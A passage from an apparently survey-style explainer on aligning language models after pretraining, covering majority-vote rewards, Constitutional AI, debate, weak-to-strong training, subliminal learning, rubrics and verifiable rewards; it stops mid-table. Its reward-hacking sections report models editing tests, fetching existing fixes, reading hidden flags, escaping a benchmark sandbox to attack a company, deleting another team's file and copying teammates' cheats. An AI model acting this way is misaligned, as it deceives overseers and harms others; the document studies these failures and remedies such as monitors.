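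Shared errors do not cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share of rewards using one rule based on answer length, the update lost its direction. A medical misconception that affects many questions could do similar damage.

Long training is also risky. He et al. trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, and rewarding agreement with the majority vote at first worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Other measures of confidence also failed as rewards. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty per token produced repetitive ones. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics withstood prolonged training on majority votes.

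Majority voting is weakest on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often as difficulty rises. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on competition problems for which nearly all its majority answers were wrong. The model's answers became almost unanimous, and its accuracy fell to zero. Human labels are scarcest for hard questions, so voting is least reliable where developers most need a substitute. Earlier preference training can make voting even less reliable because, as Cao and colleagues note, it often damages calibration.

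### Self-critique and Constitutional AI

A vote needs answers that software can compare, which rules out most questions about how to behave. For those, a model can judge its own answers against a written standard, on the assumption that criticising an answer is easier than getting it right at once. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this approach at Anthropic to make a model less harmful. The "constitution" is a short list of principles. The starting model had learned from human ratings to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. Training began with four steps:

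1. The researchers gave the model a request likely to produce a harmful answer. Asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
2. They asked it to identify what was harmful about its answer. It replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. They asked it to rewrite the answer. The new version advised against hacking and explained why.
4. They repeated the critique and revision with randomly chosen principles, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions.

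The resulting model then wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a model chose the better answer in each pair according to one of the principles. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, which replaced human labels for harm, and on human judgements of helpfulness. They then used reinforcement learning as in section 4.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Part of the advantage probably came from a change in the standard. Earlier raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, whereas these crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Still, rewriting a principle is much quicker than collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

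Outsiders can also read a written principle and argue with it. But the model has to interpret the principle, and *Living constitutions* (2026) notes that the quality of AI feedback is limited by the ability of the model that gives it. The model may also apply a different standard. When *Reflect* (2026) ran a common self-critique method, the model sometimes based its feedback on principles it had probably learned in earlier training, such as helpfulness, instead of the constitution in the prompt. Prompts that referred explicitly to the constitution worked much better. Even so, outsiders can't tell exactly what signal the model received just by reading its constitution.

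Developers have since used constitutions for other purposes. *Open Character Training* (2025) gives models one of 11 personas. It uses a constitution written for each persona to generate pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation, then trains the model on text in which the model reflects on itself. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the developers of the Swiss model Apertus used principles derived from Switzerland's constitutional values. The same work warns that constitutional training can make a model less helpful, and that training on model-written text can cause a small model's outputs to degenerate, as happened with Llama 3-8B.

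### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Developers can use this to get a base model to act as an assistant. If the prompt begins with several exchanges in which an assistant answers honestly and politely, the model tends to continue in the same way.

The examples make every request slower to process, and they can interfere with unrelated questions. Context distillation removes the need for them. The model answers many questions $x$ with the examples $c$ in the prompt, and developers then train it to give the same answers without them, so that

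$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \approx p_{\text{old}}(y \mid c, x)$$

Meta used the technique for Llama 2, and again for Llama 3 to make its code more readable. Cao and colleagues warn that nobody fully understands what a model learns from examples in its prompt, so distillation may also make unwanted biases permanent. Research on subliminal learning, described below, shows that distillation can transfer more than the text appears to contain.

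### Task decomposition

A model that can't solve a large problem may be able to solve its parts. An assistant with a patient's 1,000-page record could split it by year, have separate copies of itself summarise each part, and combine the summaries. In iterated distillation and amplification, developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly. The improved model can split up and solve a larger problem, and the cycle repeats. People may be able to check the work on each part even if they can't check the whole answer.

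The approach assumes that splitting up a problem isn't the hardest part of solving it, and that errors don't build up. If an answer depends on 20 parts and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer will be right only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). Some problems also consist of steps that depend on one another, so the copies can do little in parallel. Cao and colleagues cite successes in summarising books and fixing bugs, but they consider the general assumption hard to prove or disprove.

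### Self-play and debate

AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at the board game Go by playing against itself. A language model can play against itself too, but conversation has no rules that determine the winner. In one version of self-play, the model writes answers and a copy of it judges them. If the judge stays the same while the writer improves, the writer can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Another version trains the model to prefer existing reference answers to its own. This training stops helping once the model can match the references.

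In several systems from 2025, one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. R-Zero rewards the first copy for problems on which about half of the second copy's answers agree, and treats the most common answer as correct. On a yes-or-no question, an even split doesn't indicate which answer is correct. The vote can be more informative on an open question, since the correct answer may get half of the votes while the wrong ones split the rest. For programming tasks, Absolute Zero checks answers by running the code instead of taking a vote, which makes it an example of environment feedback.

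Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses competition to help a judge who knows less than the debaters. Two models argue for different answers, and the judge decides who won. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Cao and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice may have no idea who is ahead in the middle of a game but can tell who has won at the end.

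The survey cites a 2024 experiment in which debate made the outcomes significantly more truthful, and more persuasive debaters made them more truthful still. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared debate with having the judge question a single model that is trying to persuade it, and with having the judge answer alone. Both comparisons are necessary because debate is useful only if the judge does better with it than without help, and a single persuasive model might do harm. Training debaters to win rewards whatever persuades the judge, so debate shares a weakness with human ratings if the judge has predictable biases.

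### Copying a stronger model

Imitation is simpler when a better model is available to act as the teacher. Developers first need instructions for the teacher to respond to, and they usually have a model write these too. The model can produce new instructions from a few examples, make existing ones harder, or write a question that a given passage of text would answer.

A student model learns from a teacher model's responses or preferences. LLaMA-GPT4, for example, learned from GPT-4's answers to a set of instructions. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored other models' answers, and Zephyr learned from those scores through direct preference optimisation. Cao and colleagues consider preferences the better way to convey what people want, because copying answers teaches skills more than values.

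Imitation is limited mainly by the teacher, which caps how well aligned the student can become and may pass on its biases, including sycophancy (section 4). Using several teachers helps only if they have different biases. A student can also copy its teacher's outputs without copying its representations, as happened with the students trained on bird images in section 3.

### Learning from a weaker model

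If models surpass people, there will be no stronger teacher to copy. Weak-to-strong training is a way to study this situation in advance, with a weak model standing in for the human supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work that OpenAI first released in 2023, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. The measure of success is

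$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | more than 20% with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
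| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in ability |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT's answers | about 10% |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by the smallest margin on the task closest to preference training. On the language benchmarks, the researchers also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in ability.

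Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong pretrained model already has good representations of the task, so the labels only need to bring them out. Their main results measure accuracy, which is only indirect evidence for this. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews several theories of the effect, including one that predicts it when the strong model cannot fit the weak model's mistakes. That condition may fail for human raters. If people consistently prefer flattery, a strong model can easily learn the pattern, and the mistake will transfer.

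Later results show that the gains depend heavily on the data and the models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) found that students often did worse than their supervisors when the test data differed from the training data. Learning how much to trust each of several weak supervisors improved the results. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the two models were closer in ability, which is discouraging for people who have to supervise far more capable models.

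The best result so far came from AI systems doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents search for better training methods, using small Qwen models as supervisor and student. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the project as a test of whether AI can help alignment research keep up with AI progress.

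Some of the agents' methods used the strong model's representations to correct the labels. One, which recovered 93%, trained a probe on the strong model's activations, without labels, to find a direction for truth. It then gave the most weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak supervisor agreed. Another, which recovered 75%, kept examples whose labels matched those of nearby examples in the strong model's activation space. Both fit the idea that the strong model already represents what the supervisor's labels are meant to teach.

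The 97% figure makes the problem look closer to solved than it is. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the scores depended on correct labels, which would not exist for tasks beyond human ability. The agents also found ways to cheat, such as trying many random seeds and keeping the best. The leading method transferred to mathematics and programming, but another top method produced no significant improvement when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system.

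### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire traits that don't visibly appear in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model in its prompt that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student's training data doesn't include the prompt, yet the student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. This is context distillation, except that the outputs have no apparent connection with the trait.

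In these experiments, the teacher and the student start from the same model. A short calculation suggests why that matters. Suppose the student has weights $\theta$ and the teacher has slightly different weights, $\theta + \Delta$. Their outputs on the number task then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, and

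$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\big) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the task, and it may also transfer some of the teacher's other behaviour. A student that started from different weights would have a different $J$, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The cat-loving teacher differs from the student in its prompt, not its weights, so the calculation is only a guide to that case.

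Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students often pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, training on data from a teacher instructed to love emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. They also measured how the instruction changed the teacher's activations and added the same change to an untrained student's activations. The resulting shifts in the student's answers correlated with the trait transfer produced by training (0.35 to 0.81). The numbers the students trained on therefore seem to carry traces of a change in the teacher's representations. Every teacher and student pair shared a starting model, so the results don't show whether transfer requires one.

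The effect is fragile, at least in open models. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The effect was strongest when these matrices had an intermediate capacity, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model normally named the wolf as its favourite animal in 9% of answers. With the best setting, training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, under Qwen's default system prompt, raised this to 50% in tests with the same prompt, but only to 13% in tests with an empty one. When the system prompt named the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 98%.

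Developers who filter training data for harmful content could therefore miss a trait, and they could miss it again if they test the model with the wrong prompt. Cloud and colleagues found the effect much more reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA also explains those results.

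## How can feedback from other models and from environments align a model?

A second model can grade a model's outputs, and an environment, such as a set of software tests, can show whether they worked. Developers use both kinds of feedback where human labels are too expensive or unreliable. Training on this feedback makes the model better at earning good grades and passing tests, which usually makes it more useful too. But a capable model can often find ways to pass a test without doing what the test was meant to check.

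Cao and colleagues sort model feedback by its form: a score, a right-or-wrong verdict, or a written critique.

### Scores and AI judges

The reward model from section 4 gives its feedback as a score. Besides using this score for reinforcement learning, developers can have the language model write several answers, keep the one with the highest score and train on that. They can also use the scores to adjust the language model's token probabilities while it writes, which avoids training it but makes every answer slower.

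A reward model can also learn from comparisons made by an AI judge instead of people, as it did for harm in Constitutional AI (section 5). The judge is a language model that chooses the better of two answers, often according to a written principle. Cao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which training on an AI judge's labels worked at least as well as training on human labels.

AI judges have biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt. Developers can show each pair in both orders and drop the pairs for which the judge's choice changes, but that wouldn't remove a preference for long or confident answers.

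Errors in the scores matter more when developers select or train for high scores. Suppose a score $r$ is the answer's true quality $q$ plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The average quality of answers with score $r$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, r$$

If the reward model's errors vary as much as the answers' quality does, picking high-scoring answers improves quality by only half as much as it raises the score. Training can do worse, because it moves the model towards unusual answers. The reward model was trained on few answers like these, so its errors on them may be much larger. The score can then keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. The KL penalty from section 4 limits this by keeping the model near its starting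 point.

### Right-or-wrong verdicts

On a mathematics problem, a verifier can give a verdict of right or wrong instead of a score. An outcome verifier checks only the final answer. If developers know the correct answer, they only need to compare the two. Otherwise, they can train a model to predict whether an answer is correct, using language model solutions they have already marked right or wrong. A process verifier checks each step of the solution. Developers can use either kind of verdict as a reward or to choose which solutions to train on.

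Suppose a hospital's assistant has to work out a dose. A child weighs 44 pounds and needs 10 mg of a drug per kilogram per day, split into two equal doses. The child weighs 20 kg, so the daily amount is 200 mg and each dose is 100 mg. The assistant makes two mistakes that cancel out:

| What the assistant writes | Process verifier | Outcome verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 44 pounds is 10 kg. | 0 (wrong conversion) | – |
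| 10 × 10 = 100, so the child needs 100 mg a day. | 1 (follows from the step before) | – |
| Each dose is therefore 100 mg. | 0 (not divided by two) | – |
| Answer: 100 mg | – | 1 (correct) |

If the reward comes from the outcome verifier, training makes both mistakes more likely. The solution gets zero reward if the reward is instead the lowest score that the process verifier gives to any step. The difference would matter if a doctor split the same daily amount into four doses, because the assistant's reasoning would again give 100 mg, twice the correct dose.

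The main problem with process verifiers is getting labels for the steps. Paying people to mark every step is expensive, so some researchers estimate the labels by sampling. A model finishes the solution many times from each step, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. After the wrong step "44 pounds is 10 kg", a model that makes no further mistakes will answer 50 mg, so the step gets a low label. But an attempt that also forgets to divide by two will reach the correct answer, 100 mg, and count as a success. Labels made this way keep some of the weakness of outcome verification.

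### Written critiques

Unlike a low score, a critique can identify what is wrong with an answer, such as a dose that is too high for a patient with kidney disease. Developers usually get critiques by prompting a language model, either a separate one or, as in Constitutional AI, the one that wrote the answer. They then train the answering model on its revised answers.

In their 2024 survey, Cao and colleagues cite evidence that models have knowledge they fail to use when answering but can use when judging an answer. That would explain how a model's critique of even its own work can add useful information. But critics also miss errors, and their mistaken objections can make a good answer worse. At the time of the survey, researchers were using critiques mainly to improve individual answers and had explored their use in training much less.

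### Rubrics

Much of what people want from an assistant has no single correct answer to check. Since 2025, many researchers have handled such tasks with rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer against a known solution is the special case with only one criterion.

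A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining the possible causes and 1 for plain language. An answer that omits only the ambulance advice would still get 4 of the 9 points, or 0.44. People therefore have to decide which failures are unacceptable, and the weights have to reflect their decision.

Rubrics are also useful where a correct answer exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematical reasoning that penalise spurious steps that a reward for the final answer alone would accept. It also covers a study in which combining rubrics for open questions with answer checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

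In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) tested rubrics on 671 web-page tasks. The rubrics had about 26 items per task, such as whether the page worked and how it looked. The AI judges ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.90 depending on the judge. But when comparing two pages, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties may account for part of the disagreement, but it is a concern because training depends on judgements of individual outputs, not on average rankings of models.

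When judges received only source code and screenshots, models also learned to exploit them by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that clicks, scrolls and fills in forms on the live page before scoring it. Training with this judge produced better pages, and their length stayed stable.

### Simulated and real conversations

Cao and colleagues list four kinds of environment feedback: social interaction, values gathered from the public, results from tools, and physical or simulated worlds. In the first two, a language model usually still makes the judgements, so the category is broader than its name suggests.

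To get feedback from social interaction, researchers simulate a society of several language models that talk to one another. In Stable Alignment, a 2023 method, the models discuss answers to questions about social issues, and the researchers turn these discussions into training data. The model learns first by imitating good answers, then from criticism, and then from revised answers. In a 2024 method, the model plays everyone whom an instruction might affect. If a user asked for help with a plan to quit without notice, the model could play the user's colleagues and employer, then revise its answer based on what happened to them.

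These simulations need few resources and harm nobody. But the simulated people can react only as the language model predicts, and most of the simulations keep social norms fixed, although real norms change. The feedback is therefore closer to the self-critique in section 5 than to experience of society.

Real conversations provide evidence that a simulation can't. The Qwen Team collected conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each of the engineers' reactions. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. People rarely praise good work and tend to move on to the next request. The labelling model also recorded whether each complaint was fair, since users are sometimes wrong. Training on these reactions improved results on all five of the team's internal tests, by 13.3 percentage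 points on one of them. Patients' reactions to medical advice would be a much weaker guide, because patients may never find out that advice they liked was bad, whereas engineers soon notice when code fails.

### Values gathered from the public

A research team wrote the principles in the original Constitutional AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write them instead. They recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

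The researchers used the votes to sort participants into opinion groups, and found two. They then scored each statement $s$ by its "group-aware consensus":

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This multiplies the probabilities that a random member of each group $g$ agrees. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. If the groups are equally large, a statement with 100% support in one and 72% in the other has the same overall support but scores only 0.72. The cut-off for the constitution was 0.723, so the first statement would be included and the second would narrowly miss.

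*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula partly avoids this problem, because a large group can't push through a statement that a smaller group rejects. But it protects only the groups that the researchers identified. A minority whose members are spread across both groups would have little influence on the score.

The researchers reworded the statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained a model on them with Constitutional AI. They trained a second model in the same way, but with the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities.

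The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions, such as disability, of a standard test. The two models were about equally good at mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%) and general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%), and people who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, whereas the other refused to answer. But the public model's stated opinions matched those of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining more often to give political opinions, as its principles on impartiality would encourage.

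This is evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. It is less certain that the model does what the public asked, because the researchers had no direct measure of how well it followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is where people most often disagree. As with any constitution, a model still had to interpret the principles (section 5).

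### Tools and verifiable rewards

Tools give feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes a test. CodeRL (2022), an early system, ran unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's behaviour, and used the results in reinforcement learning. Other early systems put error messages into the prompt so that the model could correct its code without any change to its weights.

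The first approach has grown into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now one of the main ways of training models to reason and to act as agents. The reward is 1 if the output passes an automatic check and 0 if it doesn't. In a common version of the method, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that task. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight pass, each of those gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

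The check needs something definite to compare with, so the method's usefulness depends on verifiable ground truth, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes. For programming tasks, the Qwen Team gets this ground truth from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to it. An automated program takes an accepted change that fixed a reported problem, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the project to its state before the fix. If the tests fail on this version and pass once the fix is applied, the model gets the problem report and the broken project, and the tests determine its reward.

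Tests can still be a poor measure of whether a model has solved the problem. Some reports in the data consisted of a few words, or relied on private discussions that the model couldn't read. Some tests checked something unrelated to the report, or required the program to reproduce a typing error. A correct solution would fail these tests, and training would discourage it. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, so repeated failure may be due more to the task than to the model. After an AI judge filtered out faulty tasks, training gave better results on two of three public benchmarks and similar results on the third.

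### Physical and simulated worlds

Feedback can also come from acting in an environment. Real robots are slow and can break things, so much of this research uses simulators. In a 2023 study, a language model explored a simulated environment, sometimes with a goal and sometimes without, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on a record of what happened. Other researchers train the model as it acts, rewarding it when it reaches a goal such as putting a cup in the sink.

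Feedback from simulated environments can teach a model about physical consequences that text describes poorly. Cao and colleagues warn that simulators allow far fewer actions than the real world, and that most simulators are separate from one another, so what a model learns in one may not carry over to the next. A goal also specifies only part of what people want. For example, a robot told to put a cup in the sink can break a plate on the way and still meet its goal, unless the feedback also penalises breakages.

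### Reward hacking

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The model that reached the right dose through wrong steps failed in a related way, but it made mistakes, whereas a model that reward hacks exploits a weakness in the check.

Models can exploit software tests because the tests check only the finished code, not how the model produced it. The Qwen Team found that its models searched for the original fix online, edited the tests, or wrote code that handled only the cases in the visible tests. The team had already deleted later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. Even so, the model retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. A reward based on the tests alone would therefore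 have encouraged the model to retrieve existing solutions.

Cheating on a test can have consequences outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Models that learn to cheat in training can also start to misbehave more broadly (section 7).

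### How often models cheat

The security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests each model on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and reports the average share of runs in which the model cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

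| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest and lowest results are too far apart for the difference to be chance, but smaller differences could be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

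The range shows that current training methods don't inevitably produce models that cheat often. The companies' methods differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the range which part of the training made the difference. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that more capable Anthropic reasoning models cheated less on its programming problems. But it warns that the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the more capable models may still cheat on harder problems.

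Low rates of reward hacking may also depend on an agent working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents like these rarely cheated alone, but 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the result was accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The behaviour also carried over to new problems where agents had no teammates' work to look at. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one.

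All such figures depend on how researchers detect cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to review everything an agent writes and does, and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss cases. Efroni avoids this problem by planting weaknesses in the tasks and using software to detect when an agent exploits them. The resulting count is reliable but covers only the planted weaknesses.

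### What lowers the rate

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges, each of which required finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% honestly. In many of the other passes, they had looked up a published solution or read the flag from the testing system's files.

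Kouremetis then tried a short instruction to solve the challenge legitimately, and a longer one that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more than they had without an instruction. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system. Instructions help a great deal, but they can't be the only safeguard.

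The Qwen Team instead changed the training so that a monitor read the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edits, and reduced the reward when it found a known shortcut. An AI reviewer periodically looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The results are averages over three sets of software problems.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
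|---|---|---|
| Used a shortcut | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests using a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse, although the model solved far more problems honestly. This evidence has a serious weakness because the same monitor shaped the training and counted the honest solutions, so a model that had learned a shortcut missing from the list would appear honest. An independent check, such as planted weaknesses, would help to show whether the model stopped cheating altogether or only in ways that the monitor detects.

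### Rewards and representations

All these signals normally come from text or actions. A judge reads an answer, a test runs a program, and the Qwen Team's monitor reads a log of commands. If $R$ is the resulting reward, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights in the direction

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is again the probability that the model produces output $y$. The reward is a single number that determines how strongly to encourage or discourage an output. As with preference training (section 4), it doesn't specify which representations should produce that output. One model could represent the child's weight as a quantity, while another with the same expected reward has only learned which doses tend to follow which wordings.

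Process verifiers don't remove this freedom, because they check the steps the model writes and not the computation behind them. A model could recall "100 mg" from a similar question and then write a flawless derivation. Varied tests can make it harder to succeed with a poor representation. If the questions change the patient's weight, the units and the number of doses, memorised answers will soon fail and an internal representation of weight becomes useful. But many representations could still pass, and the reward doesn't favour the one most like a clinician's. To reward a particular representation, developers would have to compute part of the reward from the model's activations, for example with a probe (section 8).

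## What does this training change inside a model?

Post-training mostly changes how a model uses representations it learned in pretraining. In models compared before and after post-training, the location of factual knowledge and the direction for truth barely change, while the direction for refusing requests changes a good deal. But small internal changes can have large effects. Training on a few thousand examples of insecure code can make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

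### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that alignment changes little became popular when *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model style by training a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without any preference training. People then compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models of the time. They rated its answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, which won the other 57%. So a little data can make a base model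 behave like an assistant, but this doesn't show that further training would teach only style.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the token choices of Llama-2-chat, a post-trained model, with those of its base model. The researchers had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the two models differed most at the start of an answer. The researchers also found that a prompt with three worked examples could make strong base models perform about as well as their post-trained versions.

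The percentages may understate the change. In an answer of 300 tokens, the other 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and a single one can change the rest of the answer. "You can take these together" and "You cannot take these together" differ by one word but give opposite advice. The base model was also continuing the chat model's earlier words, so it never had to start an answer itself. Agreement on tokens is also weak evidence about representations, because two models can have similar output probabilities and very different activations (section 3).

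### Later evidence from reasoning

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* provided the main early counter-evidence. This 2024 study found that style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples of a task, as the hypothesis predicts. But performance on tasks such as mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept improving, roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is performance, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to the results. Models could also learn facts from after their pretraining data ended, and use them in later tasks.

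Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (section 6) has since become a more important test, because it produces large gains in reasoning. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way, named SimpleRL and DAPO after their training methods. SimpleRL's next-token probabilities were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions, and DAPO's were at more than 83%.

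The team then tested whether the few differences mattered. One model wrote an answer, but wherever the two models' probabilities differed enough, the next token came from the other model. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. It counts only swaps that changed the token.

| Who wrote the answer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
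|---|---|---|---|---|
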